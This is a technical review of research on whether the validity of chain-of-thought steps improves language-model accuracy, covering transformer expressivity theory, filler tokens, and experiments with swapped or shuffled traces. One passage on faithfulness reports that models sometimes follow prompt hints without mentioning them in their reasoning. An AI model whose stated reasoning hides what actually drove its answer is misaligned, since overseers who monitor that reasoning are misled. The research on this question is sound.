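# Evidence that valid intermediate reasoning steps improve accuracy and generalization in language models

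## What is in dispute: the form of reasoning steps or their content

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When a question takes several steps to answer, the model usually does better if it writes out the steps before answering. The text between the question and the answer is called the chain of thought. A trace is one particular chain of thought, whether a model wrote it or a researcher supplied it for training. Researchers agree that traces raise accuracy on many tasks, but they disagree about why. The natural explanation is that the steps contain intermediate results that the model uses. The rival explanation is that the gain comes from the form of the trace (its format, length, order and style), and that it matters little whether the steps are correct for the problem.

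Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, popularized chain-of-thought prompting by putting a few worked examples before the question. One problem asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. After examples that gave only answers, the model answered 27. After examples that included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, worked examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models.

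### How models compute with steps and learn to write them

To choose each token, a model makes one forward pass, in which the whole text so far goes through a fixed number of layers to produce a probability for every possible next token. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions. The apple problem requires serial computation, in which each step depends on the one before, because the addition needs the result of the subtraction. A model that must answer at once has to do both operations in a single pass. If it writes "3" first, the 3 becomes input to later passes and only the addition remains. A modern network can easily do two operations in one pass, but a long chain of them can strain it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) bases much of its case for written reasoning on this limit. It cites proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal that, in an idealised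 setting, a transformer (the network design behind these models) can use written steps to carry out a computation with as many steps as it writes.

Models also learn to write steps through training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust a model's parameters to make supplied texts more probable. A training text can be just the apple problem followed by "9", or it can include a trace, the working between problem and answer, which the model learns to reproduce token by token. The procedure doesn't check the working, so a trace that got the subtraction wrong would train the model to get it wrong. Training on traces can greatly improve accuracy, even in tiny models. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models of 124 million parameters on synthetic word problems. On problems of fifteen operations, the model trained on correct steps answered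 99% correctly, against 25% for a model that gives the answer without steps.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use supplied solutions. The model writes its own attempts, a program compares each final answer with the correct answer, 9, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the answer. An attempt that ran "23 − 20 = 4, 4 + 6 = 9" would earn the full reward, because its two mistakes cancel. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an influential reasoning model, rewards the answer and the output format regardless of what the reasoning trace contains.

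A process reward goes to individual steps and would penalise "23 − 20 = 4". It often comes from a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, point out that this name covers two kinds of scorer. Some learn from labels that mark steps as correct or incorrect, and others learn from estimates of how often a solution reaches the right answer from that step onward. A wrong step could score well with the second kind if solutions often reach the right answer from it anyway.

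### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that reasoning steps help can mean at least five things. Each trace in the table goes between the apple question and the answer 9. It satisfies its own claim and all the claims above it, but not the next one down.

| Claim | Trace before the answer 9 | What the trace lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens help | A row of dots | Any resemblance to reasoning |
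| A reasoning-like format helps | Roger had 5 balls. 2 cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. | Anything about the apples |
| Problem-specific information in the trace helps | 23 apples, 20 used. 23 − 20 = 4. Then 6 more. 4 + 6 = 10. | A correct subtraction |
| Correct steps help more than wrong ones | 23 + 20 = 43. No, lunch used up the 20. 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. | Soundness from start to finish |
| The whole trace must be a valid derivation | 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. | Nothing |

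The trace about Roger's tennis balls belongs to a different problem. When experimenters train a model on problems paired with the wrong traces, they are using swapped traces. These keep the form of reasoning but remove the content, which is the facts and intermediate results specific to the problem at hand.

Each trace in the table does more than the one above it, but the claims do not imply one another. When Wei and colleagues prompted models to write only dots, one for each character in the equation that solved the problem, accuracy was about the same as with no steps, although full traces helped a great deal in that setting. Other researchers have got models to benefit from filler tokens after special training. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired short and long solutions that a language model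 judged to follow the same plan. In thirteen independently trained reasoning models, the longer solutions were no better on competition mathematics, with accuracy half a percentage point lower. Some other models did gain from length, and the extra text in their winning solutions tended to contain checks of earlier results. Restatement and elaboration never distinguished winning solutions from losing ones.

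Problem-specific information can also matter without an orderly derivation. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) altered finished reasoning traces from three large open-weight models and made each model state its answer immediately. On problems from the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, masking every digit reduced accuracy to zero, while masking every letter did not reduce it. Shuffling the lines changed accuracy by at most one point on these problems but lowered it by two to ten points on programming problems. The models were evidently using the mathematical content. But a finished trace usually contains the answer, and masking the digits hides that too, so the experiment tests how a model extracts a result already in the trace rather than how it found that result.

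Unlike the other claims, in which validity is a benefit, the claim that the whole trace must be valid makes it a requirement, so a single correct answer after a faulty trace refutes it. The claim that correct steps help more than wrong ones compares averages, so no number of such cases would refute it, and neither would some valid traces that end in wrong answers.

### The two positions

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the fullest statement of the view that the content of reasoning steps is irrelevant or nearly so. The group, at Arizona State University, accepts that intermediate tokens improve accuracy but denies that they need any meaning a reader could interpret. It suggests that the tokens may act as learned additions to the prompt, which could help just as unreadable strings can be effective in attacks on chatbots. The group doesn't go quite as far as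 calling content irrelevant. It allows that traces may sometimes be meaningful, attributes this to the human reasoning in the training text, and exempts calls to external tools, which the tool must be able to process.

The evidence is of several types:

- Small transformers trained on the search records of a maze-solving algorithm often reached correct paths after writing invalid searches, as Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found.
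- In the same mazes, models trained on swapped traces mostly matched or beat models trained on correct ones.
- Reinforcement learning on final answers took one maze model from 56% to 89% accuracy while the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%.
- Pretrained models fine-tuned on incorrect traces for question answering outperformed models fine-tuned on correct ones.
- Other groups trained models on traces with wrong mathematics or missing steps and still improved them.
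- Trace length, which many take as a sign of effort, stopped tracking difficulty once the mazes differed in kind from those in training.
- The long traces that taught other models best were the ones human readers found hardest to follow.

The opposing position is that traces work largely through what they state about the problem, so that correct steps will on the whole lead to better answers than wrong or irrelevant ones. Its adherents expect the difference to show most clearly out of distribution, on problems longer than those in training or different in kind. Nwadike and colleagues argue for something close to it when they make the validity of steps a main target for evaluating reasoning, and Wang and Reid defend the weaker thesis that content counts for more than length. Their side, too, can point to evidence of several types:

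- Theoretical results indicate that some serial problems do not fit into one forward pass and become solvable with written intermediate results.
- In controlled training by Puduppully and colleagues, models trained on valid traces solved longer problems far more often than models trained on swapped ones.
- Experimenters who alter a step can see whether the answer changes with it, and Nwadike and colleagues cite training methods that strengthen this dependence and report better mathematics scores.
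- Scores for individual steps can guide search, pick the best of many solutions or serve as rewards, as Lee and Hockenmaier describe.
- Gains from worked examples in the experiments of Wei and colleagues were large on hard multi-step problems and very small or negative on problems with a single step.

The camps in this dispute overlap. Kambhampati also co-wrote the word-problem study, which concludes that the meaning of traces appears to matter for generalization.

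### Valid, useful, faithful

Part of the confusion comes from running together three properties of a trace. A valid trace is one in which every step is correct and follows from the problem and the earlier steps. A useful trace makes the model more likely to answer correctly. A faithful trace reports the computation that actually produced the answer. (Some writers use "faithful" for consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which Lee and Hockenmaier list as its most common meaning, and which is closer to validity.)

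On easy problems, traces that lead to correct answers are usually valid. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that had led one model to correct answers, and 48 were correct throughout. This becomes less true as problems get harder. Puduppully and colleagues used a program to check that each step used the right quantities, that the arithmetic was correct and that the trace ended at the quantity the problem asked for. Among correct answers, 0.5% had invalid traces on problems with fifteen operations, the longest in training, compared with 31.6% on problems with twenty-three. A valid trace can also be useless. When Wei and colleagues had models write the working after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no working.

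How many traces count as valid depends on how strictly a study tests them. The maze checker used by Valmeekam and colleagues rejects a trace for a single illegal operation, even though traces commonly run to thousands of tokens. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) describes a trace that fails as a whole because of one bad branch, although the model later abandons that branch and the final proof is sound. The apple trace that begins with 43 fails in the same way. Most individual steps can therefore be right even when few traces are fully valid, so 31.6% does not measure the share of answers reached without help from correct steps.

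A trace's faithfulness is separate from its validity and usefulness. A model that computes 23 − 20 = 4, uses the 4 and answers 10 has written a faithful but invalid trace. A model that has memorised the apple problem may write valid steps that played no part in its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithfulness causally, requiring that the question influence the answer only through the trace. Research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that traces are faithful. For example, models sometimes follow a hint in the prompt without ever mentioning it. The research also finds that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform the task. Faithfulness matters for monitoring AI systems by reading their reasoning, but evidence of unfaithfulness does not settle the dispute over form and content, which is about validity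 and usefulness. A trace may omit a hint that influenced the answer and still contain intermediate results that the model needed to answer correctly.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Proofs about fixed-depth networks can show, given their assumptions, that some problems require written steps. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model uses its steps in the way the proof describes. Training small models from scratch gives the cleanest causal comparison, because the experimenter can hold problems and answers fixed and change only the traces. But the results are less general, and Puduppully and colleagues themselves consider direct extrapolation to frontier systems unwarranted.

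Wang and Reid observe that, in one study that used invalid examples in the prompt, the experimenter altered the demonstrations but not the model's trace for the problem being solved. If a model sees faulty examples but writes correct steps of its own, and its accuracy does not fall, the result shows only that the examples did not need to be correct.

Inserting an error into a trace in progress is a more direct test. If someone changes the 3 to a 4 and the answer becomes 10, the model was using that number. If the answer stays at 9, the model may have ignored the trace or redone the subtraction. Chen and colleagues measured how much such recomputation can matter by deleting traces altogether. DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46% of the competition problems when it could keep writing, but none when it had to answer immediately. Supplied text also differs somewhat from what the model would write itself.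 Wang and Reid tested whether models would have produced a set of 335 wordy rewrites themselves, and every rewrite failed at the first token.

Grading steps can show whether correct steps accompany correct answers, and whether selecting or rewarding correct steps raises accuracy, provided that the grades measure correctness and not merely later success. Training on final answers alone can show whether valid steps emerge without being rewarded, which they did not in some of the maze models, but it cannot show what rewarding valid steps would have achieved. Comparisons across tasks show where traces help, but tasks with more steps also elicit more tokens, so attributing the benefit to the content of the steps requires evidence from the other designs.

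## Theory: what intermediate results let a transformer compute and learn

Researchers can use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, to work out which problems a transformer cannot solve in a single forward pass and what changes when it writes intermediate results first. Most of the results concern expressivity, meaning whether any setting of the model's parameters would solve a problem at every input length. These results don't establish whether training finds such a setting.

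### Why a single pass is shallow

Theorists usually compare a transformer with a circuit, a network of gates that each take in some bits and output one. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another. Gates on the same level can run at the same time.

A transformer layer also processes all positions in parallel. At each position, it takes weighted averages over earlier positions and passes the result through a small network. These steps reduce to addition, multiplication and division, and a circuit can do all three, even adding a long list of numbers, at a depth that does not grow with the length of the list. A transformer with a fixed number of layers therefore amounts to a circuit that gets wider as the input gets longer, but not deeper.

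TC0 is the class of problems solvable by constant-depth circuits whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. These circuits can use majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0. Essentially all known results put transformers without chain of thought inside TC0, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The exact limit depends on numerical precision. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that such a transformer stays inside AC0 if it stores each number in a constant number of bits. If the number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the input length ("log precision"), they prove that it stays inside TC0 for fixed-point numbers and leave the floating-point case open.

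### Eight bits, with and without written partial results

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The string 10110011 has five ones, so its parity is 1. The obvious method reads the string from left to right and flips the running result at every 1. The last row of the table shows what happens if the fourth partial result is wrong.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
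|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity so far, with an error at position 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that writes the second row needs very little computation for each token, because it only looks up its last partial result and the next bit and combines them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) constructs a transformer that works this way for parity and for any other finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and remembers only which of finitely many states it is in. Each token the transformer writes is the automaton's current state. The hard part is finding the right input symbol, which the model does by counting the states it has written and attending to the input position with the same number.

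A model that must answer immediately cannot process the bits from left to right unless it has a layer for every bit. It could combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, but that takes three rounds for eight bits and ten for a thousand, so any fixed number of layers is too few for long enough strings. Counting takes the same small number of levels at any length, which puts parity inside TC0. Separate gates can check in parallel whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to eight. For this string, the first five gates output 1 and the rest output 0. Adding the outputs with alternating signs gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, the parity. Parity is known to lie outside AC0, so a model without enough precision to count cannot use this method on long strings. Parity therefore illustrates how written steps work, but a sufficiently precise model can compute it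 without them.

The wrong partial result in the last row inverts every result after it, including the answer, unless a second error cancels the first. This is because each step uses only the previous result and one new bit. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, all the steps in a 100-step trace are correct 37% of the time, but the final answer is correct 57% of the time. More than a third of the correct answers would then follow an invalid trace, even though the model depends completely on its steps. So correct answers after invalid traces, which sceptics count among their evidence, do not by themselves show that a model ignores its steps. Errors cancel far less often in ordinary arithmetic than in parity, where a result has only two possible values and is easy to get right by accident.

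### Problems that outgrow a single pass

The counting shortcut works because the order of the bits does not matter. Order does matter if someone repeatedly rearranges five cups and the question is whether every cup ends up where it began. The same rearrangements in a different order can give a different result, so counting them is not enough. Li and colleagues prove that no transformer of constant depth and log precision can answer this question at every length without intermediate steps. With a number of steps proportional to the length, constant precision is enough. The impossibility result assumes that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose circuits can get deeper with the logarithm of the input length. Most experts believe this assumption, but it is unproven, and nearly every impossibility result in this literature depends on it or on a similar conjecture.

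Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, reach the same conclusion for two school mathematics tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. Both tasks use whole numbers modulo a prime, so that every number is a single token. Under the same assumption, for any fixed depth and any width that grows polynomially with the problem, there is some expression length at which a log-precision transformer of that depth and width cannot always give the right value directly. But a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can write out the working for expressions of any chosen length, though its parameter values may have to grow with that length. Modulo 11, it would turn 1 + 5 × (1 − 2) into 1 + 5 × 10, then 1 + 6, then 7, doing one operation at each step and copying the rest of the expression.

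Feng and colleagues extend the positive result to dynamic programming, which splits a problem into overlapping subproblems and solves each using earlier results. They require that the number of subproblems grow at most polynomially, that each depend on a bounded number of earlier results and input tokens, and that a small network can approximate the functions that link them. The problem of finding the fewest edits that turn one word into another meets these conditions.

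Li and colleagues give the most general construction. For any circuit with T gates, they build a constant-depth transformer that gives the same output after writing T steps, which are the gates' values in order. To write each value, the model attends to the two earlier values that feed the gate and applies AND, OR or NOT. Because each written value becomes an input token, the model can compute the next gate in one short operation, however deep that gate is in the circuit. The circuit's wiring is stored in the model's position encodings, the vectors that encode each token's position, and inputs of different lengths can use entirely different models. This is a strong assumption, because it effectively supplies the model with its program.

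What a transformer can compute also depends on the number of intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal find that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little, and they know of no concrete reasoning problem that it makes solvable. If each token is a bit, a trace of T tokens has only 2^T possible versions. When T is the logarithm of the input length n, there are only n versions, and a wide circuit can try them all in parallel. A linear number of steps lets a transformer simulate any finite automaton, and a polynomial number lets transformers solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The constructions assume a slightly altered normalisation step and an idealised form of attention that averages over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest.

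These theorems guarantee that a transformer of any given depth fails at some problem length, but they don't give that length for an actual model. For a network with dozens of layers, it might be well beyond the length of a grade-school word problem. Li and colleagues suggest that their theory explains why Wei and colleagues found no benefit from dots, since dots provide no serial computation. The explanation fits the result, but most of those word problems need only a few operations, and a theorem about unlimited lengths cannot establish that a large model had too few layers to solve them.

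Small trained models show the predicted pattern. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, three-layer transformers trained with traces were almost perfect on arithmetic, equations and two dynamic programming tasks. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy on the harder versions, even with five layers. For systems of five equations, a perfect score required writing about 500 tokens without a mistake. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators still did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

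A trace also gives a model more labels to learn from, which alone might explain the advantage. Li and colleagues tested this with a "hint" condition, in which a model had to produce the correct partial results at positions in the input but never received them back as tokens. Hints always beat training on answers alone, and even let shallow models add numbers modulo 7, a task inside TC0, at moderate lengths. But written steps always beat hints on rearrangements of five objects, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation, which theorists believe to be serial, and the margin was wide in shallow models. Without written steps, accuracy on the rearrangements mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing among five options. Hints and written steps provided the same labels, so most of the gain on these tasks must have come from reading the partial results back in.

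### What dots can do

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that tokens without content can replace a chain of thought. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item was a short string of digits, and the three items had to sum to zero modulo 10 in every digit position. With twelve items of three digits, a model that wrote dots before answering scored 100%. A model that answered immediately scored 66%, close to chance on this data, even though it made five times as many passes through the training set.

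The dots are meaningless, but the model runs all its layers at each one and can compute there. In the solution that Pfau and colleagues describe, the model adds one pair of items at each dot, searches in the next layer for a third item that completes the sum, and checks at the final position whether it found one at any dot. To test whether the model did relevant computation at the dots, they froze all of the trained model except its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them.

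Their other task was to count pairs that sum to zero in a list disguised by a shift, which was revealed only at the end of the input. The model reached 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with real traces and 78.7% when answering immediately, each the best of five runs. The filler here repeated part of the disguised input between the dots, so it had some content but no intermediate results.

Whether the dots helped depended on how the model was trained. Models trained only on dots and answers stayed at about 71% on lists of fourteen, the same as with no dots. Training on dots mixed with real traces helped when the traces listed pair sums that the model could compute independently of one another. When later steps in the traces depended on earlier ones, the skill failed to transfer to dots in eight of nine runs. So even here, the model learned to compute with dots from traces that contained true facts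 about each problem. Pfau and colleagues did not test false pair sums, so their results don't show how accurate those facts had to be.

The dots are fixed in advance, and nothing computed at one dot returns as input to the first layer, so they make the computation wider without adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) later proved, in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, that idealised transformers of fixed depth, given polynomially many such blank tokens, solve exactly the problems in TC0. Their proof uses the blanks as storage. Checking whether any combination of k items from a list of n has a certain property takes about n^k blanks, one for each combination.

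Padding can help even in theory. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) shows that, if each input length may have its own parameters, constant-precision transformers can compute everything in AC0 with polynomially many pause tokens but only part of it without them. In its experiments, two-layer models learned parity with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them. This is consistent with the counting shortcut, because the model could make one of the comparisons at each pause token. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that precision and depth largely determine what padded transformers can express, while several other design choices matter much less.

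This implies that filler should help with problems that have many independent parts, but should stop helping with serial problems once they require more sequential steps than the model's depth allows. Correct partial results should still help with those longer problems. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler improves large models' scores by roughly three to nine points on tasks such as adding two facts, which is compatible with this prediction.

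### Why correct steps can make learning easier

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their constructions do not imply that a transformer can learn to use its steps well. That also depends on what information the steps give a learner. For example, suppose the answer is the parity of certain bits in a 64-bit string, and the learner does not know which bits count. There are 2^64 possible selections. Each answer gives one bit of information, which can at best halve the number of candidates, so the learner needs at least 64 examples to identify the right selection.

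If each example also includes a correct trace, the learner sees the running parity after each bit, which flips exactly when that bit is 1 and belongs to the selection. The learner can therefore tell whether a position belongs to the selection the first time a 1 appears there. After 13 random examples, the chance that some position has shown only zeros is below 1%. So 13 examples with traces are almost always enough to identify the selection, compared with 64 or more without traces.

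The advantage is larger for models that learn by gradual adjustment. Linear algebra can recover the selection from a few more than 64 answers. But a guess that gets 63 of the 64 positions right agrees with the true answers exactly half the time, no better than a guess that gets most of them wrong. Partial corrections to a guess therefore don't improve its accuracy, and gradient descent gets almost no useful signal. Running parities provide a signal at every step. Wies and colleagues proved a formal version of this contrast for recurrent networks in 2022, and Kim and Suzuki proved one for a one-layer transformer in 2024.

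A more general bound compares how quickly examples expose wrong rules. Suppose that a learner must choose among k candidate rules, one of which is true, and wants to discard every rule that gives the wrong answer on at least a share ε of problems. Such a rule survives m random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m. To reduce the chance that any of them survives to δ, it is enough to have

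m ≥ ln(k/δ) / ε.

If the examples include traces, a wrong rule survives only if it reproduces every trace as well as every answer. Take the rule that is hardest to expose, let q be its probability of matching both on one problem, and define I = −ln q. The bound becomes

m ≥ ln(k/δ) / I.

In *CoT Information* (2025), Altabaa and colleagues named this quantity I and built a theory of learning on it. This quantity can be far larger than ε. Suppose there are a thousand rules, with a 1% chance of failure allowed, and the wrong rules change the answer on one problem in a hundred but change some written step on half of the problems. The learner would need about 1,150 examples with answers alone, and 17 with traces. Joshi and colleagues, also in 2025, showed that the number of examples need not grow with the length of the trace if the same rule produces every step.

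These results favour correct content more directly than the expressivity theorems do, because they assume that the true rule generated the traces. In the 64-bit example, swapped traces would show running parities for another string and give the learner no information about which positions count. Consistently false traces could make the learner discard the true rule.

Scattered errors are less harmful. Feng and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic traces after deleting 30% of the steps and replacing one random token in 30% of the rest. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 95.8%. Because the replacements were random, the correct token probably remained the most common continuation, and the model could still learn correct steps because it always chose the likeliest token. The result therefore doesn't show that correctness hardly matters. The experiment did not test traces that are wrong in a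 consistent way or errors in the model's own working.

Steps can also connect facts that rarely occur together in training. Texts may often mention a composer with her teacher, and the teacher with his home city, but hardly ever the composer with that city. A model that writes the teacher's name first can use two associations it has learned well. *Why Think Step by Step?* (Prystawski et al., 2023) makes this argument with a proof for simple chains of variables and experiments on small transformers. The benefit depended on training data in which closely related variables appeared together. The content of the step matters here too, since the wrong teacher would probably lead to the wrong city.

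### What kind of record the theorems require

Text that carries no information about the problem helps a transformer no more than filler dots do. Even if the text is fluent, long and full of equations, the model could have received it in advance, so it adds width but no serial steps. Under the usual conjecture, a transformer can therefore solve a sufficiently long serial problem only if its trace contains something that depends on the problem.

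An intermediate result can be useful to the model even if it looks false to a reader. A model could write 0 wherever the running parity is 1, and 1 wherever it is 0, then invert the last result before answering. Its partial results would all look wrong, but its answers would be right. Arbitrary symbols would also work, as long as the model could decode them. The suggestion by Kambhampati and colleagues that intermediate tokens need no human meaning is therefore compatible with the expressivity theorems. On long serial problems, the theorems only rule out tokens that are unrelated to the question. Training on human solutions encourages a model to use ordinary notation, in which "3" stands for three, and an error in that notation is an error in the calculation. Training on final answers alone does less to keep the model using it.

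A transformer can also reuse intermediate results without writing them as text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show that repeating a block of layers, with more repetitions for longer inputs, takes padded transformers beyond TC0 under standard conjectures. Serial problems need some way to feed results back into the computation, and ordinary language models can do this only by writing them down.

The maze experiments, in which swapped traces mostly did as well as correct ones, are consistent with this theory. The model may have enough layers to solve mazes of limited size without intermediate steps. It also writes the answer path one move at a time, using the earlier moves as input, so it can do serial computation in the answer even if the preceding search trace is useless.

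## Small models trained from scratch on correct and corrupted steps

If written steps help by supplying serial computation, corrupting them should do little harm on problems a model can solve in one pass, and more harm on problems with many dependent operations. Researchers can test this by training small models from scratch on problems they generate themselves, so they know every correct step. Two such studies, one on word problems and one on mazes, reached nearly opposite results. The studies share two authors, Vardhan Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati, so rival outlooks are unlikely to explain the difference.

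### A word problem that a program can check

Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a generator of synthetic school math problems that Ye and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each problem describes a hierarchy, such as habitats that contain animals, which have organs. It gives some quantities as numbers and defines others in terms of one another. Arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap around at 23 and every quantity is a whole number from 0 to 22.

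The paper's main example gives four facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. The correct trace defines one quantity at a time and gives it a letter:

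| Quantity | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| w, ilea per manatee | 18 | 18 |
| A, manatees per salt marsh | 3 + w = 21 | 21 |
| Q, salivary glands per manatee | A = 21 | 21 |
| m, organs per manatee | Q + w = 39 | 16 |
| z, organs per salt marsh | A × m = 336 | 14 |

The walruses are irrelevant. No sentence mentions the last two quantities, so the model has to infer from the hierarchy that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its salivary glands. It counts as a five-operation problem.

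The checking program tests each step's inputs and arithmetic, tests the final quantity, and requires every letter to be defined before it is used. The step 21 × 16 = 15 fails on arithmetic. The step m = A + w fails on inputs because it uses A instead of Q, even though both equal 21 and the result would be correct. The program checks less strictly how a step combines its inputs. In one example, a trace multiplies the number of crocodiles by the bones of a lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones of a crocodile. The trace passes because it uses the right six quantities, but its answer is wrong.

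Puduppully and colleagues trained each model on about 51 million problems with at most fifteen operations. They then tested it on 4,096 new problems at each of several operation counts, up to twenty-three.

### Clean, shuffled and swapped traces

The models differed only in their training traces. Clean traces are correct and contain only the steps needed to answer the question. For shuffled traces, the experimenters took the first 10%, 30% or 50% of the sentences, shuffled all their tokens together, and left the rest unchanged. For swapped traces, they replaced each problem's trace with one from an unrelated problem but kept the original answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by number of operations.

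| Training traces | 1–15, mixed | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 97.2 | 90.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 98.2 | 58.2 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 96.5 | 36.6 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

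The swapped model, whose traces all belong to other problems, scores 81.7% on the mixed test, but 72% of the problems in that test have seven operations or fewer. The model with no trace does better on the same test, and the swapped model never beats it from five operations upward. So the form of a trace brings no benefit on this task, and writing an irrelevant one may even do some harm. Beyond the training range, both models score about 17%, close to the 15% or so that a program would score by always answering 0. Many answers are 0 because any product that includes a zero is zero.

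One printed example suggests that the swapped model works out its answers without using the numbers in its trace, which is easy enough with two or three operations. For a question about the bones of a shark, it wrote a trace defining quantities of canned peas and canned broth, all equal to 0, and then gave the correct answer, 11. A mismatch in length does not explain the model's failure on harder problems, because giving each problem a swapped trace with the right number of operations made almost no difference.

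The clean model's advantage is too large to come from random variation between training runs. Two clean models trained the same way scored 58.0% and 47.3% on problems with twenty-three operations, so a difference of about ten points could be due to chance. Even the weaker one beat the swapped model by 30 points. Retraining the swapped models and the 30% shuffled model changed their scores by at most about five points.

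### What shuffling leaves intact

Shuffling 10% of the sentences did not measurably reduce accuracy, even out of distribution, although none of the resulting traces passed the validity check. Puduppully and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that a trace can be useful without being valid. But it does not show that the content of the steps has no effect, because 79% of the tokens still belong to ordinary, readable steps about the right problem. The shuffled block makes up the other 21% because the corruption always ends at the end of a sentence. The check rejects the whole trace because of its shuffled opening, so it cannot detect the intact steps that follow.

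The block also contains information. It has the problem's names and values out of order, and the model learns to write such blocks for new problems. In one example from the 30% model, the block looks like gibberish but contains "B" and "13" and, further on, "22" and "K". Two later steps take B to be 13 and K to be 22, which are the correct values of two quantities that the trace never properly defines. In another example, the first readable step takes 5 from the block where the problem requires 19. The rest of the arithmetic is correct, but the model answers 19 instead of 10. These are only two examples, but in both the calculation uses the numbers the model wrote.

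The position of the corrupted sentences also matters. They come first in the trace, where quantities usually depend on few others. A model can work out such quantities without readable steps, as the no-trace model's 98.2% score on five operations shows. At 30% and 50% corruption, the corrupted block covers longer stretches of the calculation, and accuracy on fifteen operations drops to 74.9% and 42.9%. The paper does not test shuffling the last steps instead of the first, which would separate the effect of the amount of corruption from that of its position.

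Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on correct traces written in a different style, which compute every quantity in the problem, needed or not, in a random but permissible order. On problems with fifteen operations, it scored 86.5%, which was lower than the clean model. On problems with twenty-three, it scored 68.7% and a second run scored 67.0%, while three clean runs scored between 47.3% and 58.5%. This may be because the padded traces often have more steps than the question needs, which gave the model practice with longer calculations. The model could therefore still solve longer problems when the style of the traces changed but their content stayed correct, whereas models trained on traces in the original style but with content from another problem lost this ability.

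### Correct answers after invalid traces

The clean model had seen nothing but valid traces, and yet 750 of its 2,376 correct answers on twenty-three operations, or 31.6%, followed an invalid one. Doubling the length of training barely changed this. The reasons for failure are more informative than the total:

| What was wrong with the trace | Correct answers affected |
|---|---|
| The program could not parse it | 352 |
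| Faulty reference, order or repeated definition | 14 |
| Wrong input, but with the same value as the right one or the same result | 234 |
| Wrong value, which a later step multiplied by zero | 119 |
| Wrong value that reached the answer and still matched | 20 |
| Other faults | 11 |

None of the 750 contained an arithmetic error. In the two largest groups of wrong inputs, the mistake did not change the result, so a reader who followed the numbers in the trace would reach the same answer as the model. In the paper's example of a trace that does not parse, the model wrote a capital U where it had defined a lowercase u, but this also made no difference because every quantity in the problem is 0. Like the cancelling errors in parity, such cases are weak evidence that the model ignored its trace. The many zeros in these problems also make mistakes unusually likely to be harmless.

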